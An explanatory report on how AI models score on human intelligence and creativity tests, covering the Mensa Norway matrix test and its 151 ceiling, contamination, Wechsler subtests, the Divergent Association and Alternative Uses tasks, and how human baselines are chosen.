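In *AIs ranked by IQ* (2024), Lott reports that 13 correct answers give an IQ of 85, and that each question is worth 3 IQ points in that range. He used the same rate to estimate scores below 85, which Mensa Norway doesn't report. At the top of his scale, according to 网易, 34 correct answers give 148 and 35 give 151. All of these figures lie on one straight line, where *r* is the number of correct answers:

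IQ = 46 + 3r

This formula is equivalent to 100 + 15 × (r − 18) / 5, the usual IQ formula for a norm sample that averages 18 correct answers with a standard deviation of 5. A machine therefore needs 19 correct answers to score above the average person.

The line also converts random guessing into an IQ of 63.5, since someone who picks one of six options at random on each of the 35 questions gets 35 / 6 ≈ 5.8 right on average. An AI system reported to have an IQ of about 64 therefore did no better than chance.

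Mensa doesn't treat the test as a proper IQ measurement. Mensa Norway's *IQ testing* describes it as unauthorised but a good indication of someone's IQ level. Mensa International's *Mensa IQ Challenge*, which uses the same test, offers it "for entertainment purposes only" and warns that people's scores often vary between attempts.

### The scores since 2024

When Lott first showed matrix puzzles to AI systems in early 2024, they failed. Google's Gemini Advanced answered the first and easiest puzzle by citing equations like A + B = C that weren't in it. But Lott noticed that GPT-4 sometimes reasoned correctly from a picture it had misread. To separate what he called "bad thinking" from "bad vision", he described all 35 puzzles in words, trying to be precise enough that a smart blind person could draw them.

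With the descriptions, GPT-4 averaged 13 correct answers over two runs, which corresponds to an IQ of 85. A system that could solve about nine of the 35 puzzles and guessed on the other 26 would be expected to get the same score, because 26 guesses yield about four correct answers. Anthropic's Claude 3, which came out while Lott was writing up the results, became the first system to score above 100.

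Lott now gives the test to more than 30 systems each week, using descriptions for some and the original pictures for others. The published score is the average of a system's last seven runs, which limits the effect of one lucky run.

The next big jump came in September 2024 with OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The Deep Dive's *OpenAI's Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test* reports that o1 answered 25 of the 35 questions correctly, a score of 121 on Lott's scale. Lott predicted then that AI systems would start scoring above 140 in 2026.

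OpenAI's o3 scored 136 in April 2025, according to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI's o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test*. Analytics Vidhya's *IQ of AI* gives 147 for GPT-5.2 Pro at its release late that year, and CryptoSlate's *GPT-5.4 Pro jumps to 150 IQ on MESNA Norway test* gives 150 for its successor in April 2026. Pulse's *The Smartest AI Models of 2026*, also from April, lists a top score of 145, shared by the image version of GPT-5.4 Pro and Grok-4.20 Expert. The two April reports may have recorded the rolling average in different weeks. By September the top score was 151, the highest possible on the test.

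### The ceiling at 151

Because the scale is capped, the September result gives only a lower limit on how good Fable 5.1 and Astra are at these puzzles.

In *IQ Progression of Large Language Models*, Jaš fitted a straight line to the best monthly scores from May 2024 to September 2025 and projected that the top score on the Mensa Norway test would reach 160 in May 2026 and 170 in September 2026. The test's scale stops at 151, so no system could have reached either score. From now on, a plot of the top scores will flatten at that limit, which won't be evidence that progress has slowed.

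The ceiling also makes the comparison with people misleading. 网易 contrasts the AI systems' 151 with the human maximum of 145, but even a person who got all 35 questions right would be given 145, because Mensa Norway reports no higher score. By the formula above, 33 correct answers are enough for 145. Lott converts AI systems' results into scores above 145, so the extra 6 points come from a difference in reporting.

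The claim that one person in 3,000 would score 151 is also uncertain, because it assumes that the bell curve holds that far from the average. To check it directly, a test publisher would need to test tens of thousands of people, since a sample of 3,000 would contain only about one person at that level.

The ranking of the top AI systems on Tracking AI depends on a few puzzles. Nearly every system solves the first ten, but only five solve number 35 and only two solve number 33. Scores of 148 and 151 differ by a single puzzle.

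Having so few puzzles also makes scores lower in the range imprecise. A system with a 70% chance of solving each puzzle will average 24.5 correct answers, an IQ of 119.5, but the standard deviation from run to run is √(35 × 0.7 × 0.3) ≈ 2.7 questions, or about 8 IQ points. Averaging seven independent runs reduces this to about 3 points. However, all seven runs use the same 35 puzzles, so averaging won't reveal whether those puzzles suit a system unusually well. CryptoSlate also notes that Tracking AI publishes no standard deviations or confidence intervals, so a lead of 3 or 4 points between two systems doesn't mean much.

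### Public and offline questions

Anyone can take the Mensa Norway test online, so its puzzles and answers may well be in the text and images that companies use to train their models. The presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data is called contamination. It can allow the model to recall an answer without working it out.

To deal with this, Lott made a second set of questions and kept it off the internet. According to CryptoSlate, this offline test has 100 pattern-recognition questions. The table compares scores on the public and offline tests, and scores from descriptions with scores from pictures. The 2025 figures come from CryptoSlate, except for GPT-4o's score from pictures, which comes from Voronoi (2025). For GPT-5.6 Sol, the public score comes from 网易 and the offline scores come from a Taiwanese report, ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高*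 (2026).

| System | Public test, words | Public test, pictures | Offline test, words | Offline test, pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April–June 2025 | 95 | 63 | 64 | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick, April 2025 | 106 | – | 97 | – |
| o1 Pro, April 2025 | 122 | 86 | 107 | 97 |
| o3, April 2025 | 136 | – | 116 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July–September 2026 | 145 | – | 136 | 136 |

When given the questions in words, all five systems scored lower on the offline test. Contamination would explain this, but so would harder questions, and CryptoSlate's 2026 article describes the offline test as harder. Giving both tests to the same group of people would distinguish the two explanations. If people averaged 100 on both, o3's 20-point drop would strongly suggest contamination, but if their average also fell by 20 points, harder questions would account for the whole drop.

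The differences between systems are more informative, because a harder test should lower every system's score. GPT-4o lost 31 points and fell to about the level of guessing on the public scale, while Llama 4 Maverick lost only 9. This suggests that GPT-4o's public score depended more on having seen the puzzles, or very similar ones. Jaš also found that older models still do fairly well on the public test but not on the offline one, where most of the top models are recent. He suggests contamination as a possible reason.

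One result fits neither explanation. The version of o1 Pro that works from pictures scored higher offline, 97 against 86. The offline drawings may be easier to make out, or the difference may just be noise.

The best argument against contamination as the main explanation is that scores on the private, offline questions rose nearly as much as scores on the public ones. By Jaš's figures, the top public score rose from about 80 to about 140 between May 2024 and September 2025, while the top offline score rose from about 70 to about 125. If the models had mainly been memorising published answers, the offline scores should have risen far less.

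*GPT-5.6智商首破130天才线！比99%人类聪明* (2026), on the Chinese portal Phoenix (凤凰网), reports that successive flagship models failed to score above 130 on the offline test over the following year. In July 2026 several versions of GPT-5.6 scored 136, with Claude 5 Fable next at 130. Jaš's straight-line projection for June was 140, which was only slightly too high on this test, where the ceiling did not limit scores.

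A model may still have seen puzzles similar to those in the offline test. CryptoSlate reports that Tracking AI's researchers acknowledge models may have had indirect exposure or picked up the general format. A company could train a model on thousands of other matrix puzzles without seeing Lott's. Lott also has to send his questions to a company's servers to test a model that runs there, and after enough rounds of testing, their secrecy depends on what the company does with them.

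Still, these doubts affect the exact score much more than the claim about the average person. Without the public test, o3 was still 16 points above the human average in April 2025, and GPT-5.6 was 36 points above it in July 2026. Contamination could explain the difference between 136 and 145, but it would have to be severe and affect the private questions too for the best systems' true scores to be only 100.

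凤凰网 quotes a social media user who concluded from the IQ score that, for 99% of people, GPT-5.6 was already AGI. ETtoday, however, says the score mainly reflects abstract reasoning and pattern recognition, and doesn't fully represent things like factual accuracy, tool use and planning over long tasks.

### Words or pictures

The written descriptions make the puzzles easier. In the invented puzzle above, the table already lists each box's shape, shade and number of dots. Someone looking at the drawings has to work out that these features matter, and that the size of the shapes and the position of the dots don't. Lott tried to describe the puzzles completely and without hints, but even a neutral description has to break the drawing up into features, and that is part of the problem people have to solve.

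Picture questions, by contrast, can understate a system's reasoning ability, because a system that can't see the drawing properly gets the wrong answer even if its reasoning is sound. Lott wrote the descriptions for this reason. The difference between a system's scores with descriptions and with pictures shows how much it gains from having the drawings described. For o1 Pro in April 2025, the difference was 36 points on the public test and 10 on the offline one.

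Two months later, all of the top ten systems on Lott's list took the test as text. When given pictures, GPT-4o scored 63 and Grok-3 Think scored 60. Guessing gives 63.5, so neither score shows any ability to do the test from pictures, though Voronoi presents them as the lowest IQs of the systems tested. The two systems weren't comparable to a person with an IQ of 60, who could do many things that a matrix test doesn't measure.

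By 2026 this gap had closed for the best systems. GPT-5.6 scored 136 on the offline test with both words and pictures, and Astra got its perfect score from the pictures. The objection that Lott's descriptions give models part of the solution was valid in 2024 and 2025, but it doesn't apply to the newest results.

### Twenty-five minutes

People taking this test have about 43 seconds per puzzle. The hardest puzzles come last, so someone who runs out of time misses the ones that separate a high score from a very high one. A person's score therefore depends partly on speed.

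The time limit on an IQ test has no obvious equivalent for a machine. CryptoSlate points out that an AI system has instant access to the whole prompt and isn't limited by human processing speed. It could finish the test in seconds, or work on each puzzle for far longer than any person could in the time allowed, depending on how much computing power someone is willing to pay for.

The human average on these tests comes from people working under a time limit. Suppose the average person gets 18 questions right with the limit and would get 22 right without it, with the same spread. A system that got 22 right would have an IQ of 112 on the existing scale but 100 on the untimed one. It's hard to say which comparison is fairer. If we care how fast people can solve problems, the system should have a time limit too, but if we only care whether they can solve them, people shouldn't have one either.

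### Models on the Wechsler test

Besides matrix puzzles, the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, which psychologists give in person, covers vocabulary, general knowledge, memory and speed. In Scientific American's *I Gave ChatGPT an IQ Test. Here's What I Discovered*, a clinical psychologist describes trying a standardised test on the chatbot in 2023 and calls it the ideal test-taker, with no sign of anxiety or poor concentration. 网易 reports that its verbal IQ was 155, yet it couldn't answer a riddle that asked for the name of the father of Sebastian's children. The psychologist couldn't give it the non-verbal parts because it had no "eyes, ears and hands".

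A year later, a group mostly from Google tried a much larger part of the test on ten models. Galatzer-Levy, Munday and colleagues (2024), in *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI*, turned the questions into prompts, and two clinical psychologists scored the answers against the norms for people aged 25 to 29. Three of the test's four index scores were possible, each on the IQ scale:

- **Verbal comprehension** covers things like defining words, explaining how two words are alike and answering general-knowledge questions.
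- **Working memory** covers repeating strings of digits forwards and backwards, putting mixed letters and numbers in order, and mental arithmetic.
- **Perceptual reasoning** covers visual tasks: matrix puzzles, choosing the pieces that make up a picture, balancing drawings of scales and spotting what's missing from an image.

These are the results for the six models that could take images:

| Model | Verbal comprehension | Working memory | Perceptual reasoning |
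|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 136 | 150 | 50 |
| GPT-4o | 141 | 150 | 58 |
| Gemini Flash | 114 | 139 | 50 |
| Gemini Goldfish | 141 | 145 | 52 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 138 | 150 | 50 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 145 | 145 | 81 |

The 2024 models scored above the average person on the verbal measure but not on the perceptual one. Only about 0.2% of people in the norm sample had a verbal score that far above their perceptual score.

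The high scores should be discounted somewhat because a person hears the digits once and has to remember them, whereas a model has them in its prompt the whole time and can copy them. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues acknowledge that turning tasks into prompts sometimes gave the models an advantage because they could see the full context. The instructions occasionally put the models at a disadvantage too. When told to "Listen", some replied that they were text-based assistants and couldn't hear.

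The low scores probably reflect a real weakness, but its severity varied by task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored at the 50th percentile for balancing scales and the 25th for matrix puzzles, while Claude 3 Opus scored at the 0.1st percentile for both. All six models scored at the 0.1st percentile for spotting what was missing from an image.

None of the models got an overall IQ. The fourth index measures processing speed, and Galatzer-Levy and colleagues saw no clear way to give those tasks to a model while following the procedure that the human norms depend on. Giving a model a single "Wechsler IQ" without that index would break the test's scoring rules. The researchers also had to leave out a task that involves arranging physical blocks, but the rules let them substitute another.

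### What later models can do

Some recently published results are about the same generation of models. Petrova (2026), in *Artificial intelligence models show massive gaps on traditional human intelligence tests*, reports on a study by the computer scientist Sherif Abdelkarim and colleagues, who gave 18 models, including GPT-4, a set of IQ tests first published in 1996. The best models scored about 125 on the text questions and 103 on the visual ones. None got more than 20% on puzzles with a missing number, and every model got zero on counting shapes hidden inside a larger pattern. These results describe older models than those available in 2026, when the study came out.

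Language models no longer show this weakness on matrix puzzles, at least. GPT-4o was near the bottom of the human range on the Wechsler version in 2024, and two years later Astra solved all 35 puzzles on the Mensa Norway test from pictures. The tests are different, but it's hard to believe that a system with a perfect score on one would be anywhere near the 0.1st percentile on the other. Results on other abstract puzzles support this. ARC Prize lists GPT-6 at 98.5% and 95.0% on the two earlier versions of its benchmark.

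Results on matrix puzzles don't show how well a model handles other kinds of perceptual reasoning. On the Wechsler test, people have to notice, for example, that a woman standing next to a sign has no shadow although the sign has one. This requires knowing what a scene normally looks like and noticing what is missing, whereas a matrix puzzle has an empty box that shows where to look.

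## Creativity tests given to language models

A creativity test is harder to mark than a matrix puzzle on an IQ test, which has one right answer, because somebody has to judge how good the ideas are. Psychologists usually call an idea creative if it is both new and appropriate, so a string of random words isn't creative even if it is new. Most creativity tests given to language models measure something narrower, divergent thinking, which is the ability to produce many different or unusual ideas in response to an open prompt. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle, 2026) explains that measuring divergent thinking became psychologists' main way of assessing creativity partly because they could quantify it.

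### Ten unrelated words

The psychologist Jay Olson developed the Divergent Association Task (DAT), in which test-takers name ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible in all their meanings and uses. The rules exclude proper nouns and technical terms. A program scores the first seven valid words, so a few misspellings don't invalidate a response.

The program represents each word as a long list of numbers, called an embedding, computed from statistics on which words appear together in a huge collection of text. We can picture each list as an arrow in a space with many dimensions, where words used in similar contexts have arrows that point in similar directions. The semantic distance between two words is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their arrows, so it is 0 when the arrows point the same way and 1 when they're at right angles. Olson's example in the University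 of Toronto's *AI more creative than most* is that "cat" is close to "dog" but further from "thimble".

The score is the average distance over all the pairs, multiplied by 100:

DAT score = 100 × (sum of the distances) / (number of pairs)

Seven words make 21 pairs. Four words make only six, which is enough to show the method. These distances are invented:

| Pair | Distance |
|---|---|
| cat – dog | 0.25 |
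| cat – thimble | 0.85 |
| cat – justice | 0.95 |
| dog – thimble | 0.87 |
| dog – justice | 0.93 |
| thimble – justice | 0.95 |

The distances add up to 4.80, so the average is 0.80 and the score is 80. Suppose the test-taker had written "hurricane" instead of "dog", and its distances from the other three words were 0.91, 0.93 and 0.91. The total would be 5.50 and the score about 92. One close pair matters less in a list of seven words, where changing one distance from 0.90 to 0.25 lowers the score by about 3 points. Real scores mostly fall between 50 and 100.

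### Uses for a brick

In the Alternative Uses Task (AUT), which Guilford described in 1967, people list as many uses as they can for a common object in a limited time. Zhuo, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity*, give the example of a brick. Building a house is a typical answer, and using the brick as a paperweight is a more creative one.

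Human judges rate the answers for originality, and testers may also count them, a measure called fluency. Counting favours language models, which can keep listing answers indefinitely, so a fair comparison has to adjust for the number of answers.

Rating by hand is slow, and it depends on the judges' own sense of what is creative. Some researchers therefore use software that measures the semantic distance between the object and the proposed use. Others use a language model trained on human ratings. *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026) reports that the scores from one such program, OCSAI, have a correlation of 0.81 with those of human raters. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of scores rose and fell in perfect step, and 0 that they had no linear relationship.)

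The Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking are a standard set of open-ended exercises. In the verbal exercises, people might, for example, imagine the consequences of an improbable event, and in the figural ones they complete unfinished drawings. Human raters score the results.

### The first comparisons

Koivisto and Grassini (2023), in *Best humans still outperform artificial intelligence in a creative divergent thinking task*, gave the Alternate Uses Task (AUT) to 256 people and three chatbots. The chatbots did better on average and, unlike the people, rarely gave poor answers, but the best human ideas matched or beat the chatbots'. Also in 2023, Erik Guzik and colleagues gave GPT-4 the Torrance tests, and it scored in the top 1% for originality and fluency.

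Hubert, Awa and Zabelina (2024), in *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative*, compared GPT-4 with 151 people on three tests, including the Alternative Uses Task (AUT) and the Divergent Association Task (DAT). They found that GPT-4's answers were more original and elaborate, even when they controlled for the number of ideas.

Chen and Ding (2023), in *Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4 outscored 96% of people on the DAT when it was set to always choose the most likely next word. With that setting, a model gives the same list every time, so the 96% figure is based on very few words.

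In other studies from these years, people did better than AI. *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* attributes the conflicting results to differences in method. Testing conditions do seem to matter. In *Time-on-task and instructions help humans to keep up with AI*, Carolus, Koch and Feng (2025) found that people compared better with AI when they had more time and clear instructions.

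In a September 2026 review, *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners*, Huang, Liu and Yang (2026) report that models beat the average person on divergent thinking in most independent comparisons, by between 0.5 and 2.6 standard deviations. If scores follow the normal distribution, a model's average answer is ahead of 69% of people at the low end of that range and more than 99% at the high end. The range is too wide to give a model one percentile for "creativity". Huang and colleagues also say that the advantage depends partly on how many ideas the models produce.

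### A hundred thousand people

*Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, *Scientific Reports*, January 2026) has the largest human sample of these comparisons. It uses the DAT results of 100,000 people from five English-speaking countries, half men and half women, with equal numbers from five age groups. The participants had heard of the test through the news, social media or word of mouth and took it on its website, so they may have been more interested in creativity than most people.

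The main comparison covers nine models from 2023 and early 2024. Each took the test 500 times, in a new conversation each time. Only GPT-4 had a higher mean score than the human participants. The difference between Google's Gemini Pro and the humans was not statistically significant, and the other seven models, including GPT-3.5 and Claude 3, scored lower. GPT-4 Turbo was newer than GPT-4 but did clearly worse.

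Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues then added models released up to June 2025. Several scored above the human mean, but none reached the mean of the top half of people.

The human data in Zhuo and colleagues' study roughly show the size of these gaps. The 26,585 participants averaged 80.86 on the DAT, with a standard deviation of 6.58. If their scores followed a bell curve, the top half would average about 86 and the top tenth about 92. The real figures are probably a little lower, because the scores extend further below the average than above it.

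If scores follow a bell curve, the mean of the top half is at the 79th percentile, so a model could outscore three quarters of all people and still fall below that mean.

GPT-4 came close to that when the researchers raised its temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At the highest of three temperatures it averaged 85.6, better than 72% of people, and its answers became more varied. But Nakajima and colleagues found that a higher temperature raised the scores of some model families and lowered those of others.

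The prompt also affected the scores. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both scored higher when the researchers told them to choose words with different origins. They scored lower when told to use opposites, because opposites such as "light" and "darkness" are close in meaning. The human participants all had the standard instructions, so a model's percentile depends partly on how much effort someone puts into its prompt and settings.

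### From word lists to writing

In the same study, the researchers also asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the open model Vicuna to write haikus, film synopses of up to 50 words and stories of up to 200 words, with 100 examples of each. For comparison, they took human haikus from a poetry website and a random sample of synopses from a film database, but they had no human stories.

They scored each text by the average semantic distance between its words. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 at all three kinds of writing, but the human haikus and synopses scored higher than either model's. (Confusingly, the abstract of a 2024 version by Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues said that models could surpass people at creative writing, although its results also put the human texts ahead.)

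This is weak evidence about who writes better. Haikus are traditionally about nature, and the human ones strayed further from that subject, which may have raised their scores. Good writing can also use words that are close in meaning. On a second measure, based on how hard a text is to compress, people were ahead on haikus but behind on synopses.

### Newer models

*Human versus Machine Creativity* (2026), by Dawei Wang, Difang Huang, Haipeng Shen and Brian Uzzi in *Nature Human Behaviour*, is another large comparison on the DAT. It covered 9,198 people and 215,542 answers from models including GPT-4 and DeepSeek, according to the Academy of Mathematics and Systems Science's *揭示人类与大语言模型发散性创造力的本质差异与协作潜力(黄棣芳与合作者)* (2025). People and models both averaged about 79, according to HKU Bulletin's *Beating the Bot* (2026). People's scores ranged from about 35 to 95, while the models' ranged only from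 70 to 85.

Shen hadn't expected the models' average score to match the human average, but afterwards thought it made sense because the models learn from human data, so "on average, they should score the same as us". That reasoning doesn't hold for every test, since the best models now get every question right on matrix puzzles rather than scoring at the human average.

Asking the models to be more creative didn't help. Their scores fell when the researchers told them to answer as Leonardo da Vinci, Marie Curie or Steve Jobs, according to the study's preprint, *A large-scale evaluation of the collaborative potential of human and machine creativity*.

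Creativity scores have not risen the way IQ scores have. Haase, Hanel and Pokutta (2025), in *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?*, tested 14 models and found no improvement over the previous 18 to 24 months. All of the models beat the average person on the Alternative Uses Task (AUT), but only 0.28% of their answers reached the level of the top 10% of human answers.

Zhuo and colleagues tested 35 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4, 700 times each. They fitted a curve to the DAT scores with a separate term for each company's family of models, so it's possible to work out each family's average from the coefficients. The simplest case is Kimi 2.6, the only model in its family. It has 1 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). In billions that is 1,000, which has a base-10 logarithm of 3, so its average score was:

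72.85 + 1.52 × 3 + 6.05 ≈ 83.5

The same calculation, using the average logarithm for each family, gives these results:

| Group | Number of models | Average DAT score |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi | 1 | 83.5 |
| Mistral | 4 | 82.1 |
| Llama | 2 | 81.3 |
| People | – | 80.9 |
| ERNIE | 2 | 80.8 |
| Claude | 2 | 78.8 |
| GLM | 3 | 77.7 |
| OpenAI | 5 | 76.8 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 75.4 |
| Qwen | 11 | 70.0 |

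The OpenAI and Claude families scored below the human average, though a family average can hide one strong model, and OpenAI's includes the old GPT-3.5 Turbo. Bigger models generally did better, but the gains shrank with size, and the fitted curve peaks at about 95 billion parameters and then falls. The exact peak is uncertain because Zhuo and colleagues had to estimate the sizes of the OpenAI and Claude models.

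The models scored higher when they wrote plot summaries for 250 real films. Based on the coefficients for this task, OpenAI's models scored about 73 and Kimi about 74, compared with 72.6 for summaries by people. The score again measures how far apart the words are in meaning. The models may have memorized some of the films from their training data.

Another study, *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026), reports average DAT scores of 81.1 for models and 78.4 for people, with GPT-5.4 scoring highest among the models. So whether current models score above the average person on the DAT depends on the study. The human average alone varies by more than 2 points between these studies, about as much as the gap between people and models in most of them.

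### Many people against one model

A model's mean score comes from giving one system the same test hundreds of times, while the human mean comes from giving it once to each of many people. Comparing the two means shows how good a typical answer is, but it reveals very little about the best answers or how much answers vary.

Suppose people's answers average 80 with a standard deviation of 7, a model's answers average 84 with a standard deviation of 3, and both follow the bell curve. The best answer from four people and the best of four answers from the model will both score about 87 on average. With 100 of each, the best person will average about 97.5 and the model's best answer about 91.5. People are therefore the better source if we can collect many answers and choose the best, even though the model is better if we want only one.

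Models also repeat themselves much more than different people repeat each other. In Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues' study, 70% of GPT-4's lists contained "microscope", and more than 90% of GPT-4 Turbo's contained "ocean". People's most common word, "car", appeared in 1.4% of their lists. HKU Bulletin reports a similar difference in Wang and colleagues' data, where random draws of 1,000 words contained an average of 577 different words for people and 181 for models.

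Newer models still repeat answers. Schapiro and colleagues found "quasar" in 39 of GPT-5.4's 40 lists. They distinguish between giving different answers when asked again and connecting distant ideas within one answer, which GPT-5.4 did better than any other model on the DAT.

They also looked at Hivemind, a benchmark that measures how much a model's answers to the same open-ended question differ. The questions come from real conversations with ChatGPT, such as a request to suggest a smartwatch feature for elderly people. Hivemind scores had a correlation of −0.59 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of general capability, so more capable models tended to give less varied answers. On a similar benchmark, NoveltyBench, the correlation was −0.32.

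Dolan (2026) reports in *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models* that Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett found different models gave very similar answers on creativity tasks, even though the models matched or beat people individually. Switching to another company's chatbot may therefore not add much variety. People who get ideas from these systems may also end up with more similar ideas. Zhuo and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser titled "Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content".

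Repeated answers aren't always a fair objection to the claim that a model matches the average person, though. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues point out that a model has no memory of its earlier attempts. If a person took the DAT 500 times and had their memory wiped after each attempt, they might keep writing "car" too. Comparing the model with an individual is right if the claim is about one system matching one person. But if a company replaces 500 people with 500 copies of a model, it loses the variety among those people, which the mean score doesn't measure.

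### What a random word list scores

The DAT measures the distance between words, so a list can score well without suiting any purpose. Nakajima and colleagues drew 500 lists of ten random nouns from WordNet, a large dictionary database, and no model family beat these lists at any temperature. Schapiro and colleagues wrote a simple program that chooses words that are far apart in the embeddings. It scored 94.1, well above the average for people and models.

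Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues found that every model scored higher with the DAT instructions than when simply asked for a list of ten words, so the models were responding to the task rather than choosing words at random. Still, the random lists show that a high score doesn't require creativity. People can't easily pick words from a dictionary at random in their heads, so a high score probably does reflect something about how they think, but we can't assume the same about a machine.

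Models may also have learned from their training data what kind of list scores well on the DAT, since the task and its scoring method are public. Nakajima and colleagues found that most model families scored higher when the prompt named the test and asked for the highest possible score.

In Nakajima and colleagues' alternative, the Conditional DAT, the model gets a cue word and must list nouns that are far apart in meaning but still related to the cue. For "unity", Gemini 2.0 Flash's list included "fragmentation", "harmony" and "coalition". Random words fail because they are unrelated to the cue. The smaller model families often did best, while the more advanced ones chose words that were closer to the cue but less varied. Nakajima and colleagues suspect that the training that makes models more helpful and appropriate also makes them less original.

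### Do the scores predict creative work?

Even for people, the link between these tests and creative achievement is weak. Schapiro and colleagues cite evidence that DAT scores correlate with AUT scores at 0.32 to 0.51, and that AUT scores correlate with self-reported creative achievement at only about 0.17 to 0.22. The square of a correlation is the share of variation that two measures have in common, so the AUT accounts for at most 5% of the differences in reported achievement. If the DAT predicted achievement only through its link with the AUT, its correlation with achievement would be the product of the two correlations, or about 0.05 to 0.11.

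Schapiro and colleagues compared language models' scores on several creativity tests with their results on benchmarks for creative writing, varied output, combining ideas and proposing scientific research. They had to account for general capability, because stronger models tend to do better at everything. Scores in one creative writing ranking, based on users' votes between pairs of answers, had a correlation of 0.87 with MMLU-Pro scores, so general capability could explain about three quarters of the variation in the writing scores. A creativity test might therefore seem to predict writing scores only because it also tracks capability.

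This was true of the Remote Associates Test, which gives three words and asks for one that links them ("cottage", "Swiss" and "cake" go with "cheese"). Its correlation with creative writing was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for general capability. The DAT was the best predictor of creative writing, so it does seem to measure something relevant in models. But none of the tests significantly predicted how varied a model's answers would be, and none predicted all four kinds of creative work well.

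Expert judgments of finished writing are more direct evidence, and they have favoured professional writers. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues cite a study that used the Torrance Test of Creative Writing, which adapts the Torrance tests to judge stories. Stories by language models passed its tests 3 to 10 times less often than stories by professionals. The models were older than GPT-5.4 or Astra, so the results don't show how today's best models would do. The study also compared models with professionals rather than average people, so a model could do badly on it and still write better stories than most people.

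Scientific and mathematical work avoids some of these problems. In November 2026, Claude helped to find a proof of an open conjecture, which no DAT score would have predicted. Such a proof is new and correct, so it meets the usual definition of creativity without a judge rating its originality.

### Why creativity isn't one of Google DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind left creativity off their list of ten mental faculties for measuring progress toward AGI, partly because researchers still disagree about what creativity is and how to measure it. If we define a creative product as new and of high quality, someone has to judge the quality. That judgment is subjective, differs between fields, and is especially hard when the product has features nobody has seen before.

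They also note that novelty and quality may just be features of intelligent behaviour in general. A good solution to an unfamiliar problem has both, so it isn't clear what a separate creativity score would add to a problem-solving score.

Their framework does include several abilities that creative work uses. World knowledge comes under memory, and problem solving is a separate faculty. Cognitive flexibility, which includes producing a wide variety of distinct ideas, comes under executive functions, the abilities used to pursue a goal. This seems a sensible way to avoid arguing about the word "creativity", but it doesn't settle how to score a model like GPT-5.4. Its ten words are very different from one another, yet it gives nearly the same unusual word every time. A tester would have to decide whether "a wide variety" means variety within one answer or across many.

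## Which people the machine is compared with

The average human score on the Divergent Association Task varies enough between studies that the same model score can be above the average in one study and below it in another. To produce a human baseline, researchers have to recruit and pay people, decide what instructions, time and tools to give them, and reduce their results to a single number.

Many benchmark reports give little detail about their human comparisons. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 101 reports that introduced benchmarks made of questions about images. Of these, 52 gave no human result and another 28 gave one without the number of people tested. Only one mentioned a time limit.

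Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, found similar gaps in well-known results. The Stanford AI Index had reported that some models outperformed people on SuperGLUE, a language benchmark, but there was little information on how the human scores were obtained. Another study tested only one person before claiming that an image classifier exceeded human performance.

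### One group of people, four baselines

Suppose five people each try the same five puzzles. One solves the first four, one solves only the fifth, two solve only the first, and one solves none. There are at least four ways to turn this into a human baseline:

| Baseline | Result |
|---|---|
| The median person | 20% |
| The mean of all five people | 28% |
| The best person | 80% |
| Puzzles that at least one person solved | 100% |

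A machine that solves three of the puzzles scores 60%, which is three times the median person's score but 40 percentage points below what the group scored between them.

The right comparison group depends on the claim. A claim about the average person needs the mean or median of a representative sample, which is roughly what Burnell and colleagues propose. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems design and interpret experiments, has a much higher baseline because it is meant to compare them with experts. Its experts were 24 people with research experience in the relevant fields, each paid to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours. At least two of them then attempted each task, with the same time limit, computing budget and coding assistant, and the best attempt became the baseline. A system could score below this baseline and still be better than most of the experts.

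*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard for reporting AI evaluations. Developers who follow it should state how many people they tested, how they recruited them, and what qualifications and resources those people had. Developers also have to justify a human figure that is neither a mean nor the same measure as the model's.

### The same questions under different conditions

Kang and colleagues measured how much the testing conditions alone can matter. They took 960 questions about images from ten benchmarks, reduced each to two possible answers, and gave them to 100 people online. Each person answered questions under four conditions:

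| Time with the picture | When the question appeared | Human accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 80 milliseconds | Only after the picture | 66.9% |
| 80 milliseconds | Before and after | 68.7% |
| As long as they liked | Only after the picture | 75.8% |
| As long as they liked | Before and after | 81.0% |

The researchers also tested 20 models on the same questions. Thirteen beat the people in the first row, but only six beat the people in the last row.

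Kang and colleagues recommend the last condition as the standard because models usually get the question and the picture together. People can still score higher than they did under that condition. On V\*, a benchmark about small details in large pictures, the published human score is about 99%, but the people in this study got only 60.6% even under the last condition. They saw each picture at a fixed size, at most 6.7 inches wide, and some of the details may have been too small to make out. A model that beats them may only have had a better view. Kang and colleagues suggest letting people zoom in on such questions, or stating that the display limited the human score.

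Cowley and colleagues generalize this recommendation. People get tired and forget things, so a test that isn't meant to measure fatigue or memory should tire people and rely on their memory as little as possible. They also recommend giving people and machines the same questions, keeping members of the research team out of the sample, and reporting how much people's results varied.

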